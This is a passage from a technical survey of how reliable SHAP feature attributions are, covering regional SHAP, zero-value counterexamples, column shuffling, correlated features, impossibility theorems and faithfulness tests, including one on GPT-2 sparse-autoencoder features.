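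SHAP values need to be recalculated within each region because v originally averaged over all applicants. If the bank divides the running example's square into quarters and sorts the existing SHAP values into them, the curves for applicants with two positive features have a slope of 1.75 instead of the correct 2.5. Over the whole square, the sorted values give an R² of 0.91 and the recalculated values give 0.96. Herbinger and colleagues allow the faster version without recalculation but warn that it is less likely to detect high-order interactions.

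Laberge and colleagues developed a similar method, FD-Trees, in 2024. It looks for regions where SHAP agrees with partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *GRANITE*. They prove that when explanation methods differ only in how they treat interactions, their disagreement comes entirely from the interactions, so removing the interactions within a region makes the methods agree there.

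They tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle hire with three kinds of model. For each feature, they compared the curves for individual cases with the average curve, and measured how much of the original gap remained on test data:

| Model | No splits | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 100% | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 100% | 26% | 10% | 3% |
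| Random forest | 100% | 30% | 11% | 4% |

Eight regions are few enough to read, and these reductions are large, but the percentages are relative to each model's initial gap and do not measure how well the regional curves reproduce the model. If the interaction variance fell in the same proportion, using eight regions would raise the R² of a model's averaged curves from, for example, 0.40 to about 0.98.

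Bicycle hire suits this method because a working day is either a working day or not. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may need many regions. The two functions above make the difference clear. Suppose a model has ten independent features in five pairs and adds up five copies of one function. In the "smooth" version, each pair follows the running function. In the "switch" version, one feature in each pair reverses the other's effect at zero, as in the GADGET example:

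| Global description | Plots to read | R², smooth | R², switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve per feature | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus the five pair terms | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate curves in 2 regions | 20 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Separate curves in 32 regions | 320 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Separate curves in 1,024 regions | 10,240 | 0.96 | 1 |

Each additional interacting pair multiplies the number of regions, much as the boxes of local linear formulas multiplied, but it adds only one pair term. A pair term is harder to read than a curve because it needs a heat map or a formula, but five heat maps are far easier to study than 320 curves. If the whole model had only one switch, two regions would be enough, and two sets of simple curves might well be the better choice.

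GRANITE can also combine the two remedies by leaving pair interactions intact and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more features. On the bicycle data, this produced a single split, between working days and other days, with a heat map of hour and temperature for each. Temperature mattered most during commuting hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

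## Tests of whether global SHAP rankings match the model

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP does not show how a model combines its features, but it could still be right about which features matter. Many people use it this way and drop the features at the bottom of the list. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, cite studies of safe drinking water and invasive trees among the scientific papers that use averaged SHAP values globally. They find that under interventional SHAP, the more widely used version, a feature whose average is close to zero, or even exactly zero, can still influence the model's predictions.

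### A feature with zero SHAP that decides the score

Their counterexample is a function of two features with data that lie on a ring. The SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every point of the ring, yet the function clearly changes with that feature. They found the function with a linear program, but a smaller example can be checked by hand. Suppose that a bank has four kinds of applicant, all equally common, and that its model is

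f = x1 · (1 − 4·x2²)

| Applicant | Score | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score in the table equals x1, so the bank could predict all of them from x1 alone. But SHAP ranks x2 above x1, with mean absolute values of 0.5 for x2 and 0 for x1.

The error appears in the calculation for the applicant at (1, 0). When x1 comes first, interventional SHAP overwrites x1 with 1 in all four rows of the data. Two rows become (1, 1) and (1, −1), applicants who do not exist, and the model gives each of them −3. The average over the four rows is −1, so learning x1 seems to lower the score by 1. When x1 comes second, x2 is already fixed at 0, and learning x1 raises the score from 0 to 1. SHAP averages the two effects, so x1 gets a value of 0.

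The training data do not determine a model's scores for applicants who do not exist, so those scores can be almost anything. Still, an exact cancellation takes deliberate design, and the counterexample does not show that trained models often come close to one. The counterexample also requires that some feature combinations never occur in the data. In the running example, f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2, the features are independent and every combination occurs, so neither feature could have zero SHAP values throughout and still affect the score.

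### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a model does not depend on a feature anywhere in the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of that support. The extended support includes every combination of feature values.

With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. A SHAP value of zero for x1 means that

f(x1, x2) = v(2) + v(none) − v(1)

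where v(2) depends only on x2 and v(1) only on x1. If this holds for every combination, both sides can be averaged over x2. The left side becomes v(1), and the right side becomes a constant minus v(1). So v(1) must itself be a constant, which leaves f depending on x2 alone. In the four-applicant example, the equation holds for the real applicants but not for every combination. At (1, 1), for instance, the left side is −3 and the right side is 1, so the averaging step fails. For more features, the proof needs much heavier algebra, but it likewise shows that x1 cannot hide once all combinations count.

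The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running SHAP, so that each row combines one person's age with another's income and a third's debt. The user then computes SHAP values on the shuffled table, also using it as the background data, and averages their absolute values. This requires no change to the SHAP software. In the example, shuffling raises the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 from 0 to 0.5, equal to that of x2, so the bank would no longer discard the feature that determines every score.

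In practice, averages are small rather than zero. For a model f with d features and scores between 0 and 1, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that if a feature's average on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature matches f with a mean squared error below d²·ε. They prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an added term for sampling error. This bound is useful because it holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly, and nobody has established how close the approximation is.

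The guarantee is weak when there are many features. A constant score of 0.5 ignores every feature and never has a squared error above 0.25, so a bound above 0.25 is uninformative. With 50 features, ε must be below 0.0001 for the bound to be useful, and below 0.000004 to guarantee a mean squared error of no more than 0.01. A feature may be safe to drop at much larger averages, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

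The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, not real applicants. If one shuffled row in a hundred resembles a real applicant, a mean squared error of 0.001 over all the rows could come entirely from those rows. Their mean squared error would then be 0.1, which is a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of exactly zero avoids this problem because the combinations it covers include real applicants.

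Finally, the guarantee supports discarding a feature with a small value, but a large value does not show that real predictions need the feature. In the example, x2 still has an average of 0.5 after shuffling, although the bank could drop it without changing any real score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to make a common practice safer, but they do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features and say that better methods exist.

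### Correlated features

Data leave gaps in the extended support mainly because features are correlated. Correlation is also what separates the two versions of SHAP. Suppose that x2 always equals x1 in the data, and drop the interaction from the running function, which leaves x1 + x2. An applicant with both features equal to x scores 2x. Many other formulas give every real applicant this same score, and their mean absolute SHAP values are as follows:

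| Model | Interventional: x1 | x2 | Observational: x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2·x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2·x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4·x1 − 2·x2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The observational values are the same in every row because they depend only on the scores of real applicants. They give x2 half the credit even in the second row, where the model does not use it. The interventional values depend on the model's formula, so they rank the features differently for models that make the same decisions about real applicants.

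An unused feature can get credit even if it does not duplicate a used one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that returns x1, a yes-or-no feature, alongside a second yes-or-no feature that tends to agree with it. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the observational mean absolute SHAP is 0.34 for x1 and 0.20 for the feature the model does not use. The interventional values are 0.5 and 0, respectively.

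Researchers disagree about which version to use, and Sarpong and Commey describe two main camps. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for managing risk, because the interventional one tests the model on inputs that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on whether the purpose is to understand a particular model, which calls for the interventional version, or to learn about the world from the data, which calls for the observational one. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats this rule.

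Chen and colleagues compared two SHAP methods using records from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value under each method, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was inevitable, because a feature's interventional SHAP value in a linear model is exactly the amount by which the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average, so the test favors the interventional method.

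The observational version can be useful because it credits features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit, although it was not in the model. An auditor could use the same effect to check whether a lender's model depends indirectly on a characteristic the lender has excluded, such as ethnicity. But the auditor would have to know that a feature can receive credit either because the model uses it or because it is correlated with features the model uses.

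Correlation also makes rankings unstable. The second and third models in the table fit the same data equally well, and which one a training run produces may depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking that puts every feature in order can be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. In its example of a lending model retrained 20 times, income ranks first by SHAP about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio ranks first the other half. It reports that the top feature changed in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. SHAP may still describe each model correctly, but it is a mistake to treat one model's ranking as a fact about lending. A bank can avoid this mistake by explaining only the model it uses.

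Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object to shuffling whole columns because it can produce impossible rows, such as a retired child, for which the model's output is unreliable. They think SHAP has the same flaw. One of their alternatives converts every feature to a normal distribution, predicts each feature from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors. If the features are related in the way the method assumes, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones.

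This advice is the opposite of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy, but the two serve different purposes. Shuffling whole columns can detect that f uses a feature anywhere, including on impossible inputs. Restricted shuffling measures the information that only that feature supplies about realistic inputs. Neither of the duplicated features in the table supplies information that the other lacks, so restricted shuffling would give both a score of zero, and a user who dropped both would have nothing left to predict with.

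### Questions that a SHAP value cannot answer

Shuffling helps when a user has SHAP values for many inputs, but a user with values for only one input is much worse off. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who uses a feature's attribution for one input to predict how the model responds to a small change in that feature. They prove that for a broad class of models, no way of interpreting the attribution is reliably better than guessing.

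The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature's value depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

There are two further conditions. First, the feature has to vary continuously around the input, with some of the background data outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models has to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are simple and piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but a class of only linear models does not.

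A model with one feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the feature be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and take an applicant at 0 with a score of 0. The SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose the score averages 0 between −0.2 and 0.2, and −1.25 outside that range. The overall average is then −1, so the SHAP value is 1. It is 1 whether the score rises, falls or stays flat between −0.2 and 0.2, so the applicant cannot tell from this value whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone.

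Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the class has both. As a result, when someone uses the attribution to decide whether, say, a model is rising or falling, the probability of being right about the worst-case rising model and the probability of being right about the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin instead also gives a total of 1.

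This result describes the worst case, and most trained models may not reach it. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this by examining a family of simple curves with a random coefficient. They find that, under a condition on the background data, the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and took 20 test inputs for each dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better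 on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Gradients and LIME predictably did better, since the questions were about small changes, which these methods are designed to measure. The experiment shows something the theorem alone does not, that the failure occurs in networks trained normally on real data.

Changing a feature and rerunning the model can be a better test of whether that feature matters near an input. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and that it moves by 1 percent or more somewhere within a 5 percent change in the feature. The output must then differ from its starting value on at least a fifth of that range, so 11 random queries have a 91 percent chance of detecting the effect, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries detect more than 90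 percent of such effects, also with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change at once, but many practical questions involve only one or two.

These questions are about single inputs, so the theorem does not directly cover a ranking averaged over a whole dataset, but it does undermine two common ways of reading global plots. One is treating SHAP values near zero as proof that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The other is inferring from a beeswarm plot that raising a feature would raise the score for the people whose dots lie on the right.

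The theorem is consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' positive result. A SHAP value of zero at one input doesn't determine the model's behaviour nearby, because behaviour elsewhere can offset it. Zeros at every point of the extended support rule out such offsetting.

### Comparisons with interpretable models

If a model is simple enough to read, explanations of it can be checked against its own formula. Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, checked LIME and KernelSHAP this way on individual predictions. They began with small ReLU networks trained on German credit data. Software can split such a network into its exact linear pieces, and they took the "true" feature ranking for each applicant from the coefficients of the piece that applicant falls in.

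Agreement fell steadily as the number of pieces rose. At 634 pieces, LIME put on average 13 percent of the top five features in the right position and KernelSHAP 19 percent, compared with about 5 percent expected from randomly ordering the 20 features. The two methods also agreed less with each other, matching on the position and sign of 82 percent of the top five features with 11 pieces and 24 percent with 634. However, the networks had begun to overfit at around 150 pieces, so the worst figures come from models that a careful developer would have rejected.

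Sun and colleagues then used ten datasets and four types of model, with 50 test cases for each. They measured agreement with a weighted rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and counts disagreements near the top more heavily. Averaged over the datasets, their results are:

| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| GAM with interactions, built from trees | 0.49 | 0.70 |
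| GAM with interactions, built from small networks | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Small ReLU network | 0.80 | 0.79 |

KernelSHAP's individual scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.96, and Sun and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable enough for high-risk decisions. The GAM without interactions has the lowest agreement in the table, which is surprising because Bordt and von Luxburg found that KernelSHAP recovers the curves of such a model almost exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest that both methods suit networks made of linear pieces, but this does not explain why SHAP would fail on a GAM.

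A mismatch in the answer key is more likely. SHAP measures each curve from its average height, so an answer key that uses a different zero point can rank features differently even when both rankings are correct. The networks raise a related problem, because a coefficient measures a slope, while a SHAP value measures a difference from the average. Low agreement may therefore reflect this difference in what they measure rather than an error in either. Users who read SHAP values as slopes still have reason to be cautious.

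In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked features globally by mean absolute SHAP value, kept the top few, and fitted a linear surrogate to the black box using only those. In 100 simulations with exact SHAP values, the rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the surrogate's coefficients averaged 0.46. Just over half of the selected features had no clear positive or negative effect.

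A global SHAP ranking can disagree with the coefficients of a linear fit even when the SHAP values are exact. In a model such as a·x1² + c·x2, with independent features that are symmetrical about zero, SHAP ranks x1 first if a is large enough. But the linear coefficient of x1 is zero, because the score rises equally on both sides of the average. The SHAP ranking correctly puts x1 first, but it doesn't show that the effect is U-shaped.

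On seven real datasets, with a random forest as the black box, the fidelity of the surrogate varied widely:

| Dataset | R² of the surrogate | Selected features with a clear direction |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.98 | 100% |
| Air quality | 0.96 | 81% |
| Energy efficiency | 0.93 | 88% |
| Californian house prices | 0.80 | 88% |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.64 | 100% |
| Concrete strength | 0.61 | 98% |
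| Bicycle hire | 0.40 | 64% |

The top features and a straight-line formula describe the forest almost completely on the power plant data, but miss most of what it does on the bicycle hire data. A SHAP bar chart looks much the same in both cases, so a reader could not see this difference from the chart. Even when the formula has fairly high fidelity, its coefficients may be unstable. On the Californian data, they changed far more between resamples than on any other dataset, so a reader should not rely on their exact sizes.

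A low R² here can occur even if SHAP picked the right features, because those features may have curved effects or interact. Kim and colleagues also did not compare SHAP with other ways of choosing the same number of features, so the study is better evidence about what a ranking omits than about whether it is correct.

### Rankings with known answers

The most direct check on a ranking is a simulation where researchers choose which features matter. SHAP has done well in several of these. The simplest, from *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020), is a test that any useful method should pass. The outcome depended only on the first of two independent features. A logistic regression learned coefficients of 11.98 and 0.04, and the SHAP values for the first feature were about a hundred times as large as those for the second.

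In a harder test, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements from patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. Both versions of SHAP found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking would at every position on the list, and the observational version found more than the interventional one.

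This happens because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. If it picks the wrong one, the interventional ranking repeats the mistake, while the observational ranking spreads credit over the whole group, including the gene that matters. Chen and colleagues note that training with a different penalty, the elastic net, makes the model itself spread its weights this way. The observational ranking did better here because it described the model less literally. That suits a biologist, but a validator who has to find out what the bank's model uses would want a more literal description.

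The same caution applies to the feature-selection test in *Explainable AI for Trees*, which also used the process that generated the data as its reference. In that test, mean absolute SHAP outperformed two older scores. The paper also used 21 measures to compare eight methods of explaining individual predictions, and TreeSHAP performed best overall on a kidney disease dataset and two synthetic ones. These results support the SHAP values for individual predictions, from which the rankings are built, but do not test the rankings themselves.

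Correlation between features makes these tests harder to pass and interpret. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) estimates a global Shapley score, with confidence intervals, for five features with true importances of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With independent features, the estimates were off by less than 0.013 on average, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time. In a simulation with two strongly correlated features, the intervals for those two contained the true value only 77 and 70 percent of the time, though the method still detected that both features mattered.

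*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports simulations in which Shapley scores, and most scores based on leaving one feature out, substantially underestimated the importance of a pair of correlated features. The paper's own method recovered the intended values. However, those values depend on a particular view of how correlated features should share credit, so another definition of importance could reverse the result. The correct ranking of correlated features can therefore be disputed even when the simulation's formula is known.

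SHAP rankings can also be compared with those from other methods. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) ranked features on five datasets, including bicycle hire and Californian house prices, using a decomposition designed for dependent features. The average rank correlations with SHAP's rankings were between 0.91 and 0.93. This eases the concern that the choice of method drives the result, but the paper warns that agreement does not establish accuracy. Two methods built on similar averages can share the same errors.

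### SHAP inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a case where methods agreed with one another more than with the truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained two small classifiers on these features, one linear and one a neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and applied SHAP to both.

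On the neural classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured a feature's real effect by switching it off inside GPT-2 and recording how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. When they strengthened features instead, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was only 0.28.

They also compared each sentence's own SHAP values with values averaged over 2,000 sentences. For 100 sentences, they took the features that either method ranked highly and calculated how well each predicted the effects of switching them off:

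| Classifier | Features compared | Size of effect: local | Averaged | Direction of effect: local | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | All | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all features included, the averaged values did far worse than the local ones, but much of this gap was an artefact of inactive features. A feature that matters across many reviews may be inactive in a particular sentence, and switching it off then changes nothing. Once Xie and Al-Moubayed excluded inactive features, the averaged values predicted the size of the effects better than the local ones for the neural network, and about as well for the linear classifier. A global ranking can therefore indicate which features are influential when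 active, but not whether they are active in a given case.

The averaged values remained much worse at predicting direction, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys this information. Their formula suggests that the cause is chance instead. They averaged signed SHAP values, not absolute ones. For a linear classifier, the result is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. The same averaged values were used for all 100 test sentences, which would make a chance error look consistent.

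Positive and negative values cannot cancel in mean absolute SHAP, but it gives no direction. The test is also indirect, because SHAP explained the classifiers while the switching-off experiment measured GPT-2. A feature could matter a great deal to a classifier but hardly affect GPT-2's choice between two words, and a low correlation would then not mean that SHAP had misdescribed the classifier.
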